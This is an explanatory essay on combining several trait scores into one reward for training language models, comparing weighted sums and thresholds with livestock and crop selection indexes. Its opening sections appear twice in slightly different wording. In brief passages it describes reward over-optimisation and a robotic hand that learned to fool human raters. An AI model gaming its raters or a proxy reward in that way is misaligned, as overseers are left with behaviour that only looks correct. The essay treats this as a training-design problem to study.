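# Combining several traits into one training reward with weights, minimums and maximums

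## What does it mean to reward a system on several traits at once?

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a number that rates it, and adjusts so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. AI companies use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after the models have learned to predict text and respond to instructions. The companies nearly always want more than one quality from a model. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions should be accurate, help the person asking, and avoid causing harm. But the training algorithm takes only one number per answer. A composite reward is a rule that combines several ratings into this number, and the choice of rule affects which answers the model learns to give.

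### How training changes the model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The reward is the number an answer receives. In robotics or games, a policy takes many small actions in a row. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a language model's whole answer usually counts as one action with one reward, and that the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model just wrote.

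For some tasks, a person can write the reward as a rule. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Nobody can write a rule like that for good medical advice, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to supply the reward. Casper, Davies and colleagues divide this procedure into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). People rate or compare answers, the reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model rates highly.

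Most recipes also charge the policy for drifting away from where it began. This charge is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler. It compares how probable the policy's answers are now with how probable the starting model would have made them. If an answer had a 2% chance at the start and has a 20% chance now, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. The average of that quantity over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, and training maximises

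average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β is a setting that the developers choose. A large β holds the policy close to the starting model and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. The penalty is common but not universal: *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent training runs that omit it.

Group-relative training, or GRPO, is an algorithm that comes up often in this field. It samples several answers to the same prompt and computes a reward for each. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training makes answers with a result above zero more probable and answers with a result below zero less probable.

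### Why the algorithm needs one number

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the main methods of this family, including GRPO, to one objective, the average reward over the answers that the policy produces. In the basic update that follows from this objective, the algorithm works out how to change the model's parameters to make each sampled answer more probable, then multiplies that change by a number derived from the reward. A positive multiplier makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and a larger multiplier in either direction produces a larger step.

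Suppose now that an answer earns three rewards, one each for accuracy, helpfulness and safety. If they disagree, the algorithm has no single direction to move in. Applying all three updates one after another would not avoid the problem, because (for small steps) that is the same as adding the three rewards together with equal weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) puts the difficulty formally. Several rewards give several maximisation problems, and in general no single policy solves all of them. The usual workaround is an index, a weighted sum of the scores:

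R = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wn·sn

Here s1 is the answer's score on the first trait, w1 is that trait's weight, and so on through all n traits. *SAW* (2026) uses the same formula for qualities such as correctness, formatting and safety, and notes that the weights usually stay fixed during training. In group-relative training, the algorithm normally adds up the weighted rewards for each answer before comparing the totals within the group, so the comparison doesn't show which trait earned the points (*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, 2026).

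The ratio between two weights sets the rate at which one trait trades off against the other. If accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and safety has a weight of 0.2, gaining one point of accuracy offsets losing two points of safety. That rate is the same whether the answer is very safe or barely safe. A high score on one trait can therefore make up for a low score on another, which is called compensation.

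Researchers have long disagreed about whether one number can ever be enough. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for this to hold, but neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions limit a single reward to goals that are all comparable on a common scale. Such a reward could not encode the goals of someone who thinks that no amount of helpfulness is comparable with a patient's injury. David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in 2021 that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and much else. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a direct reply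 that disputes whether this suffices.

The practical complaints seem to me harder to dismiss than the philosophical ones.

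## What does it mean to reward a system on several traits at once?

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a number that rates it, and adjusts so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. AI companies use this method in the later stages of building language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after a model has learned to predict text and respond to instructions. They nearly always want the model to have more than one quality. A chatbot that answers medical questions, for example, should be accurate and useful, and it should not cause harm. But the training algorithm takes a single number per answer. A composite reward is a rule that produces this number from several separate ratings, and the choice of rule affects which answers the model learns to give.

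### How training changes the model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The reward is the number an answer receives. In robotics or games, a policy takes many small actions in a row. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that with language models, the whole answer usually counts as one action with one reward, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model just wrote.

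For some tasks, a person can write the reward as a simple rule. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Nobody can write a rule like that for good medical advice, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to produce the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into three steps. People rate or compare answers, the reward model learns to imitate their judgments, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

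Most recipes also charge the policy for drifting away from where it began. This charge is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler. It compares how probable the policy's answers are now with how probable the starting model would have made them. If an answer had a 2% chance at the start and has a 20% chance now, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. The average of that quantity over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, and training maximises

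average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β is a setting that the developers choose. A large β holds the policy close to the starting model and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. The penalty is common but not universal: *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent work that omits it.

Group-relative training, or GRPO, is a common algorithm in this field. It samples several answers to the same prompt and computes a reward for each. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Answers that score above zero become more probable, and those below zero become less probable.

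### Why the algorithm needs one number

In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace the main methods of this family, including GRPO, back to one objective, the average reward over the answers that the policy produces. In the basic update that follows from this objective, the algorithm works out which change to the model's parameters would make each sampled answer more probable, then multiplies that change by a number derived from the reward. A positive number makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, with larger magnitudes producing larger steps.

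Suppose now that an answer earns three rewards, one each for accuracy, helpfulness and safety. If they disagree, the algorithm has no single direction to move in. Applying all three updates together would not avoid the problem, because that amounts to adding the three rewards with equal weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) puts the difficulty formally: several rewards give several maximisation problems, and in general no single policy solves all of them. The usual workaround is an index, a weighted sum of the scores:

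R = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wn·sn

Here s1 is the answer's score on the first trait, w1 is the weight on that trait, and so on through all n traits. *SAW* (2026) uses the same formula for qualities such as correctness, formatting and safety, and notes that the weights stay fixed in standard practice. According to *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), the standard approach in group-relative training adds up each answer's weighted rewards before comparing the totals within the group. Because the comparison uses only the totals, it doesn't show which trait earned the points.

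Weights work like exchange rates between traits. If accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and safety has a weight of 0.2, gaining one point of accuracy offsets losing two points of safety. This rate is the same whether the answer is very safe or barely safe. A high score on one trait can therefore make up for a low score on another, which is called compensation.

Researchers have long argued over whether one number can represent every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, according to which everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for this to hold, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, as a consequence, a single reward can only encode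 goals that are comparable on a common scale. It can't encode the goal of someone who thinks that no amount of helpfulness is comparable with a patient's injury. David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in 2021 that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and much else, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a direct reply.

Some practical complaints apply whichever side of that argument is right. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual workflow, in which an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains the system, looks at its behaviour, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. The engineer ends up making trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as the government responsible for a reservoir that must supply power and irrigation without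 flooding anyone. The total also doesn't show why the system preferred one action to another. If a robot breaks a vase, developers can learn from a single value only that swerving would have lowered the total by, say, 3.451 points. With separate scores, they could learn that swerving raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. Developers who record the separate scores before adding them keep some of this information, even though the algorithm uses only the total.

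### Traits, scores and proxies

A trait is a quality that the developers want, such as safety. A medical answer is safe, roughly, if people who follow it do not come to harm. The score is the number that enters the formula, such as 0.8. Developers cannot observe what happens to every reader during training, so they take the score from a proxy, a measurement that stands in for the trait. The proxy for safety might be a reward model trained on doctors' comparisons of answers, or another language model that grades each answer against written criteria.

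Some proxies measure their trait much more accurately than others. A word count measures length almost perfectly, and a program can check whether the final line of a maths answer matches the known solution. Proxies for safety and helpfulness are much less accurate. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. They describe an experiment in which people used flat images to judge a robotic hand as it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the raters could not tell this from reaching towards the object.

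*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the true reward and the proxy reward as two separate functions and uses only the proxy in training. Optimising the proxy hard enough can raise its score while the trait it is meant to measure gets worse, which is called over-optimisation. The example below ignores this problem and treats every score as accurate.

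### Three answers to a medical question

Someone with a bad toothache asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller they can take. The policy produces three answers. Answer A gives exact doses and a way to exceed the limit on the label. Answer B gives the ordinary dose with the main warnings. Answer C is rather vague and mostly sends the person to a pharmacist. The scores are invented for illustration and run from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.4 for accuracy, 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety.

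| Answer | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain index | With a safety minimum of 0.5 | With helpfulness counted only up to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.78 | removed | 0.66 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Answer A, the least safe, scores highest on the plain index. Compared with B, it gains 0.08 from accuracy and 0.12 from helpfulness but loses only 0.14 from safety. If these three answers formed a group in group-relative training, their rewards would become about +1.30 for A, −0.16 for B and −1.14 for C. Training would make the dangerous answer more probable and penalize the safest one most.

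A threshold can change this in two ways. A minimum is a level below which an answer is unacceptable whatever its other scores. A minimum of 0.5 on safety removes A, and B then beats C. The reward a removed answer should get instead depends on the design of the gate, the pass-or-fail condition that cancels or replaces the rest of the reward. A maximum is a level above which further gains earn nothing. If helpfulness counts only up to 0.7, A's total drops by 0.12, which puts it last, and B wins again. The group-relative rewards for A, B and C become roughly −1.07, +1.34 and −0.27, so training now reinforces B and suppresses A.

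Both thresholds make B the winner, but only the safety minimum rules out answers because of low safety scores. The maximum limits the credit for helpfulness, and it changes the result here because A's lead came from helpfulness above that limit. An answer scoring 1.0 on accuracy, 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.25 on safety would total 0.73 under the maximum and beat B, while the safety minimum would remove it.

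Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, make the same two criticisms of plain weighted averages. They illustrate the first with two answers that earn the same total, although one is dangerously harmful. The second is that the average rewards improving a satisfactory trait as much as improving an unacceptably low one.

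### One answer or the average of many

So far the minimum has applied to each answer separately. It could instead apply to the average over all the answers the policy gives, which is a much weaker requirement. Suppose a policy gives answer A three times in seven and answer B the other four. Its average safety is exactly 0.5, which just meets a minimum of 0.5. Its average index is about 0.746, higher than the 0.72 it would earn by always giving B. No other mix of the three answers that meets the average minimum earns as much. A developer who set the minimum on the average and trained to the optimum, with no KL penalty, would have a chatbot that gives the dangerous answer 43% of the time.

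The effect of a maximum also depends on whether it applies to the average or to each answer. If a policy's answers alternate between 1.0 and 0.4 on helpfulness, the average is 0.7, so a maximum of 0.7 on the average changes nothing. Applied to each answer, the same maximum reduces every 1.0 to 0.7, and the average counted toward the reward drops to 0.55.

The plain index has no such ambiguity, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, a fact *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses to set up its objective. Adding up the traits answer by answer therefore gives the same result as averaging each trait first. If the rule contains a threshold or is nonlinear in any other way, the order matters. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy's average return is one and a half times another's on both objectives,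 yet every run of the first policy earns a combined score of zero. Researchers call the answer-by-answer method "expected scalarised returns" and the method that averages first "scalarised expected returns".

Which version is right depends on who bears the result. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a relaxed employer and can make up for late days with early ones, so the average matters. The other pays a fine for each late arrival, so every journey has to be on time. A patient choosing a treatment is like the second commuter, as is the person with the toothache, because, as *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) notes, each patient cares about their own outcome and not the overall average. For a trait such as length, where the developer mainly pays for the total amount of text, a limit on the average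 seems reasonable.

### The choices behind the number

Anyone who builds such a reward has to decide how to score the traits, how to weight the scores, and where to set the thresholds. In the toothache example, changing any one of these decisions can change the winner. If the safety proxy had wrongly scored answer A at 0.6, A would pass the minimum and would win with the maximum applied, with a total of 0.76. If the safety weight were raised to 0.3 and the other two lowered to 0.35, B would win without any threshold, scoring 0.73 against 0.72 for C and 0.695 for A. A safety minimum of 0.9, which a cautious developer might well prefer to 0.5, would rule out both A and B and leave the person with the vague answer.

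## What did plant and animal breeders learn from selecting on an index of traits?

Breeders had to combine several traits into one number long before language models existed. A dairy farmer wants cows that give plenty of milk, conceive easily and stay healthy, but each bull is either used for breeding or not, so the farmer needs a single ranking of bulls. From the 1930s onwards, breeders and statisticians worked out which ranking improves a herd fastest and how selecting by that ranking changes each trait.

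### Three ways to choose parents

The simplest method is tandem selection, in which the breeder improves one trait for several generations and then moves on to the next. With independent culling levels, the breeder sets a minimum for each trait and discards every animal that falls below any of them. Index selection keeps the animals with the highest weighted sum of their traits. Culling levels work like the safety minimum in the toothache example, while an index lets strength in one trait make up for weakness in another.

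Lanoy Hazel and Jay Lush compared the three methods in 1942, assuming that the traits were independent and had equal variance, economic value and heritability. Under these assumptions, the index worked best and tandem selection worst. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes parents pass on. If it is 0.3 and the chosen parents are 10 units above the herd average, their offspring will be about 3 units above it.

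*A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) restates and extends earlier formulas. With n equal traits, the index improves total merit √n times as fast as tandem selection, which is 1.41 times for two traits and 1.73 times for three. Selecting evenly on n independent traits gives each of them 1/√n of the progress it would make alone, so the n gains add up to √n times the progress from selecting on one trait. The index's lead over culling levels is smaller: for two equal traits, it is 19% when the breeder keeps 80% of the animals and 9% when the breeder keeps 5%.

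These leads shrink quickly if one trait matters more than the other. Young measures a trait's importance by multiplying its economic value, its heritability and the standard deviation of its measurements. The index beats tandem selection by 41% when two traits are equally important, by 12% when one is twice as important as the other, and by 5% when it is three times as important. Young suggests that in the last case a breeder should probably select only for the more important trait. The index's lead grows when the traits conflict. If two equally important traits have measurements with a correlation of −0.5, the index beats culling levels by 22% when the breeder keeps a tenth of the animals and by 43% when the breeder keeps half.

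Young's comparison uses the best possible culling thresholds, but real breeders often set them by intuition. In *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling*, Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 cycles of crop breeding with two conflicting traits, choosing 50 parents from 5,000 plants in each cycle. Compared with culling that kept the top 10% on each trait in turn, the index was 10% more efficient at turning genetic diversity into gains when the traits had equal value, 128% more efficient when the second trait was worth 2.5 times as much as the first, and 310% more efficient when it was worth five times as much.

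The index has much less of an advantage over culling when the culling thresholds are well chosen. When Batista and colleagues searched for the best thresholds in every cycle, culling produced nearly the same gains as the index. But breeders still need to know what each trait is worth to find those thresholds. When the second trait was worth five times as much as the first, the best threshold on the first excluded only 1% of the plants.

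Culling also left a more uniform population than the index did. With almost perfect measurements, the index's total gain after 20 cycles was only 4% higher than culling's, but the standard deviation of the first trait among the parents was 1.93 under the index and 0.45 under culling. This is because culling removes plants that are excellent on one trait and ordinary on the other, which an index keeps. Batista and colleagues regard the extra uniformity as mostly an academic curiosity, but it would matter more to a developer who needs every answer to be safe.

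### Deriving the best weights

The statistician Fairfield Smith introduced the selection index for plants in 1936, and Hazel (1943) adapted it to animals. Lin (1978) credits Hazel with a method for estimating the genetic quantities used in the index, and calls the result the Smith–Hazel index.

The derivation separates what breeders can measure from what they want to improve. Write x1, x2 and so on for an animal's measurements, and g1, g2 and so on for its heritable values, the part of each trait that it can pass on. The breeder's goal H and the index I are both weighted sums:

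H = a1·g1 + a2·g2 + ...

I = b1·x1 + b2·x2 + ...

Here a1 is the value of one more unit of trait 1 with everything else unchanged. The breeder knows the values a and has to find the weights b, which requires two tables. P contains the variances and covariances of the measurements, and G contains the covariances between measurements and heritable values. If the breeder measures the same traits that appear in the goal, and the environment affects animals independently of their genes, G is the table of variances and covariances of the heritable values.

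The breeder keeps the animals with the highest I. Let i be the selection intensity, the distance between the selected animals' average index and the herd's, in standard deviations. For normally distributed traits, the expected gain in H is

i × (bᵀGa) / √(bᵀPb).

The top of the fraction is the covariance between the index and the goal, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the index. Multiplying every weight by two changes nothing, so only the ratios between weights matter. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero makes Pb proportional to Ga, which gives

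b = P⁻¹Ga.

This is also the formula for a multiple regression that predicts H from the measurements. The gains in the separate traits are i × Gb / √(bᵀPb).

Suppose the measurements of two traits are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. P is then the identity matrix, so b = Ga. The breeder values both traits equally, so a = (1, 1). If the heritabilities are 0.5 and 0.1 and there is no genetic covariance, b = (0.5, 0.1). Trait 1 gets five times the weight of trait 2 because a good measurement on trait 2 mostly reflects the animal's environment. Equal weights would reduce the total gain per unit of selection intensity from 0.51 to 0.42.

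Now suppose that the genes which improve one trait tend to harm the other, with a genetic covariance of −0.1. Ga becomes (0.5 − 0.1, −0.1 + 0.1), so b = (0.4, 0). The index gives no weight to the measurement of trait 2, because an extra point on it predicts 0.1 more of that trait's heritable value and 0.1 less of trait 1's, which cancel out. Per unit of selection intensity, trait 1 gains 0.5 and trait 2 loses 0.1, for a total gain of 0.4. Trait 2 gets worse every generation even though the breeder values both traits equally and has made no mistake.

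Young describes a similar case in Merino sheep. Selecting on an index of fleece weight and crimps (the waves in a wool fibre), based on estimates from the 1950s, would have reduced the number of crimps in later generations.

### What it costs to forbid a loss

In 1959, Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog published a remedy called the restricted index, which makes as much progress as possible on the goal while keeping chosen traits unchanged. Their example was a poultry breeder who wants to improve egg production but keep eggs at an intermediate size.

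In the second case above, the change in trait 2 is proportional to −0.1·b1 + 0.1·b2, which is zero only when the two weights are equal. With equal weights, trait 1 gains 0.4/√2, or about 0.28, and trait 2 does not change. Preventing any loss in trait 2 therefore reduces the total gain from 0.40 to 0.28, or by 29%.

The same calculation works for other minimums. The last column of the table shows the value the breeder would have to give trait 2, if trait 1 has a value of 1, for the ordinary Smith–Hazel formula to produce the same result.

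| Minimum change in trait 2 | Gain in trait 1 | Total gain | Equivalent value of trait 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 (no effect) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 3.0 |
| +0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 3.8 |

Halving the loss in trait 2 reduces the total gain by 9%, and preventing the loss entirely reduces it by 29%. Requiring a small improvement in trait 2 reduces it by 59%. A minimum on the average therefore acts like a higher value for the protected trait, and the breeder can calculate the lost gain in advance. If 3.0 seems an absurd value for trait 2, the breeder should probably allow some loss.

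If the genetic covariance had been zero or positive, forbidding a loss in trait 2 would have made no difference, because trait 2 would not have fallen anyway. According to course notes from the University of New England in Australia, unfavourable correlations make it harder to improve each trait and make the best outcome much more sensitive to the economic values. This is a problem because breeders are often unsure of those values.

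### When an extra unit is worth less and less

So far, each unit of a trait has had a fixed value. Goddard (1983), in *Selection indices for non-linear profit functions*, considers what to do when that value varies. One profit formula he discusses contains the term −n/x, where x is reproductive efficiency and n is a constant. If x is the number of offspring per mother, going from one to two saves n/2, while going from ten to eleven saves only n/110.

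Goddard finds that ranking animals by a curved formula produces less progress than ranking them by the best linear index. Parents pass on their heritable values, so for traits shaped by many genes, selection works by moving the herd's averages. For a given selection intensity, the possible changes in those averages fill an ellipse. The four rows of the table above are points on the edge of one such ellipse. Each point on the edge can be reached with some linear index, and if the traits are normally distributed, no other rule that keeps the same share of animals can go beyond the edge. The breeder should therefore find the most profitable point on the edge and use the linear index that leads there.

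The right weights then depend on how much selection will change the population. Goddard shows that the traditional index, with values taken from the current population, is best when the change will be very small, while restricted indexes are best when it will be very large. If eggs are already the ideal size, a small change in size does almost no harm, but a large one would cancel the gains in other traits.

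*Multi-trait selection with desired gains and non-linear indexes* (2025) finds that recalculating the weights every generation as the trait averages change doesn't always lead to a desirable result, because selecting on one trait also changes the others. It proposes restricted weights for such cases.

### What happened to dairy cows

For more than two decades, the official American dairy indexes counted only yield. VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, reports that the US Department of Agriculture began with yield traits in 1971. It added productive life (how long a cow stays in the herd) and somatic cell score (a sign of udder infection) in 1994, body conformation in 2000, and cow fertility and ease of calving in 2003. The current index, net merit, covers nearly 40 traits, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's page *Lifetime Merit Indexes*.

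Fertility had declined badly by the time breeders added it to the index. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that annual milk yield per cow rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, while cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive. A University of Minnesota experiment provides good evidence that selection, and not just better feed or larger farms, caused much of the decline in fertility. The university kept an unselected line of Holsteins from 1964 under the same management as a line it selected for milk. Milk yield and fertility did not change in the unselected line, while both followed the national trend in the selected line.

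The genetic conflict between yield and fertility was fairly weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites genetic correlations of −0.18 and −0.15 between protein yield and two American measures of fertility. These measures had heritabilities of only 0.04 and 0.02, so a cow's own fertility record revealed little about her genes. The weak conflict was still enough to lower fertility because breeders selected hard for yield over decades and gave fertility little or no weight.

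Putting a weight on a trait does not help unless the breeder also has records of that trait. The University of New England's *Multiple Trait Breeding Objectives*, a set of lecture slides, works through four years of selecting bulls for milk and fertility. If nobody records fertility, milk rises by 392 kg and fertility falls by 1.78 percentage points, whether the economic weight on fertility is 0, 3 or 8. With a weight of 8 and fertility records on 50 daughters per bull, fertility rises by 0.17 points and milk still rises by 352 kg. With the same weight but records on only 10 daughters per bull, fertility falls by 1.25 points.

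The stated and effective weights in net merit also differ. VanRaden, Toghiani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* that feed intake had a relative value of −14.2% but an actual emphasis of −6.8%, mainly because its genetic estimates are less reliable than those of most other traits.

Evidence from the Norwegian Red breed suggests that adding fertility to the index can help maintain it. Scandinavian breeders have included fertility and health in their indexes for many decades, and *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that the Norwegian Red's fertility stayed roughly constant between 1985 and 2005 while fertility declined globally. However, this compares different breeds on different farms, so the index may not account for the whole difference.

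The pregnancy rate of dairy cows in the United States has risen since 2000. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes part of the rise to selection for health and reproduction, but actual pregnancy rates improved more than the genetic estimates did, which suggests that better management, including scheduled insemination, also contributed. The recovery started before fertility was given a weight in 2003, so that weight cannot explain how it began. The 1994 weight on productive life may have helped, since farmers tend to cull cows that fail to conceive.

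### How far does AI training resemble breeding?

Like a breeder, a developer chooses what to reward but can reinforce only variants that appear. If none of a policy's sampled answers is both safe and helpful, group-relative training has no such answer to reinforce.

Side effects also follow similar mathematics. Each trait has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that trait's average score fastest. Let K be the table of dot products between these gradients. A small, plain gradient step on an index with weights w changes the average scores in proportion to Kw, just as selection changes a herd in proportion to Gb. A negative entry in K means that training on one trait lowers another, and a trait with zero weight can still change. The dairy industry's experience with fertility is therefore a reasonable warning for a developer who rewards helpfulness and leaves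 out safety.

The Smith–Hazel correction carries over less directly. A breeder who values traits equally should often weight them unequally, because measurements are imperfect guides to heritable values. Gradient training has no inheritance step. For a small step of fixed length, weighting each trait by its value raises the total value fastest, so w = a if the scores are accurate. If the scores are noisy, a similar correction applies, with G now holding the covariances between the scores and the true traits, and P⁻¹Ga is the best linear guess at an answer's true value.

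Goddard's argument for linear indexes is riskier to apply to training. It assumes that selection shifts the averages of a population that remains varied. A policy can put nearly all its probability on one kind of answer, and training can make a specific dangerous answer very rare. A policy can also respond differently to different prompts, with strict warnings about painkillers and none about pasta recipes, whereas a cow has the same genes in every situation. Training can therefore avoid some trade-offs that breeders face, and a threshold on each answer can do things that no linear index can.

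Breeding theory probably also describes the start of a training run better than the end. Breeders estimate P and G from ordinary animals and revise them as the herd changes. Even so, in the most accurate of Batista and colleagues' simulations, 20 cycles of index selection made the genetic correlation between the traits 64% more unfavourable. A training run can involve thousands of updates, any of which may change K, and it can produce answers the designers of the scores didn't anticipate. However, developers can test a model every few hundred steps and return to a saved copy if safety has dropped, whereas the US dairy industry took 32 years to get from its first yield index to one that counted fertility.

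## What does a plain weighted sum get wrong, and when is it good enough?

The toothache example showed both faults that Maura-Rivero and colleagues find in a plain weighted sum. A high score on one trait can make up for a dangerously low score on another, and gains on a trait that is already satisfactory raise the reward as much as gains on one that is unacceptable.

Compensation also occurs in rewards built from written criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that meeting optional criteria can offset failing essential ones, and uses a gate to prevent this.

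Rewarding gains on a trait that is already satisfactory would be harmless if all gains were equally easy to make. But if the weights are equal and the policy can improve an already helpful answer more easily than it can fix a dangerous one, training will mostly improve the helpful answers.

### Why no weights choose the balanced answer

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, scored on helpfulness and safety. The helpful answer scores (1, 0), the safe answer scores (0, 1), and the balanced answer scores (0.45, 0.45). If helpfulness has a weight of w and safety has a weight of 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so the balanced answer never has the highest total.

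The balanced answer is still a reasonable choice because it is safer than the helpful answer and more helpful than the safe one. It loses because, on a graph of the two traits, it lies just below the straight line between the other two. If it scored (0.55, 0.55), it would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

A policy that gives the helpful answer half the time and the safe answer the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced answer on both traits. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*. If policies can choose at random, the averages they can reach form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one trait without doing worse on another, and every such policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. The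 result fails for policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with two objectives, a mixture of at most two fixed policies is enough.

Every point on the edge of the attainable average scores is optimal under some set of weights, but other points may tie with it. With equal weights, every mixture of the helpful but unsafe answer and the safe answer totals 0.5, so alternating between them ties with always giving the unsafe one. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.51, always giving the unsafe answer scores highest. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, argue that adding rewards rules out policies that favour the worst-served objective. That is slightly too strong for averages, since the sum allows alternating here but gives no reason to prefer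 it.

A KL penalty breaks the tie. The best policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With equal weights, a β of 0.1 and three answers that start out equally likely, the trained policy gives the helpful and safe answers 38% of the time each and the balanced answer 23% of the time, down from 33% before training.

A good average may not help the person who receives a single answer. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three employees share three tasks involving toxic substances. Ignoring random variation, one employee would get a daily dose of 28, 10 or 4, depending on the task. Rotating evenly gives that employee an average of 14, but the example's curve for same-day harm reaches its midpoint at 25, so every third day is still dangerous. The long-run average matters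 too, because small doses do damage over months. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle only one of these timescales at a time.

### When a sum can still act as a veto

Some systems accept an answer only if its total reaches a pass mark, T. A weighted sum can then work like a minimum on a trait. To find out whether it does, suppose that trait i fails and everything else is perfect. The total is

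wi × (highest failing score on trait i) + the sum of wj × (highest possible score on trait j) over all other traits.

If the highest total score an answer can get while failing trait i is below the passing score T, no answer that fails trait i can pass. Otherwise, an answer can fail trait i and still pass by doing well enough on the other traits. When each criterion is either met or missed and the weights add up to W, a failure on trait i rules out passing exactly when the trait's weight wi satisfies wi > W − T.

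In the toothache example, an answer with safety just under 0.5 could total almost 0.9, so the pass mark would have to be 0.9 to rule out every unsafe answer. None of the three answers scores that high. If safety had a weight of 0.6 and the other traits 0.2 each, a pass mark of 0.7 would be enough. Answer A would fail with 0.44, while B would pass with 0.76 and C with 0.84. But the heavy weight puts the vague answer C ahead of the more useful answer B, because it keeps rewarding extra safety far above the minimum.

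A weighted sum can give only a few traits a veto. If the pass mark is 80% of the total, each of these traits needs more than 20% of the weight, so there can be at most four.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example of a rubric, a list of written criteria for grading an answer. The user in the example has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, which the researchers sorted into four groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of that group's requirements.

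| Group | Weight | Best total if the group fails | Share of 233 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | 174 | 74.7% |
| Possible causes | 118 | 115 | 49.4% |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 | 197 | 84.5% |
| Clear communication | 20 | 213 | 91.4% |

With a pass mark of 75%, an answer would have to recognise the emergency and cover the possible causes to pass, but it could fail both of the other groups. If the 32 criteria counted separately, an answer could miss eight of average weight, including the advice to get urgent care, and still pass.

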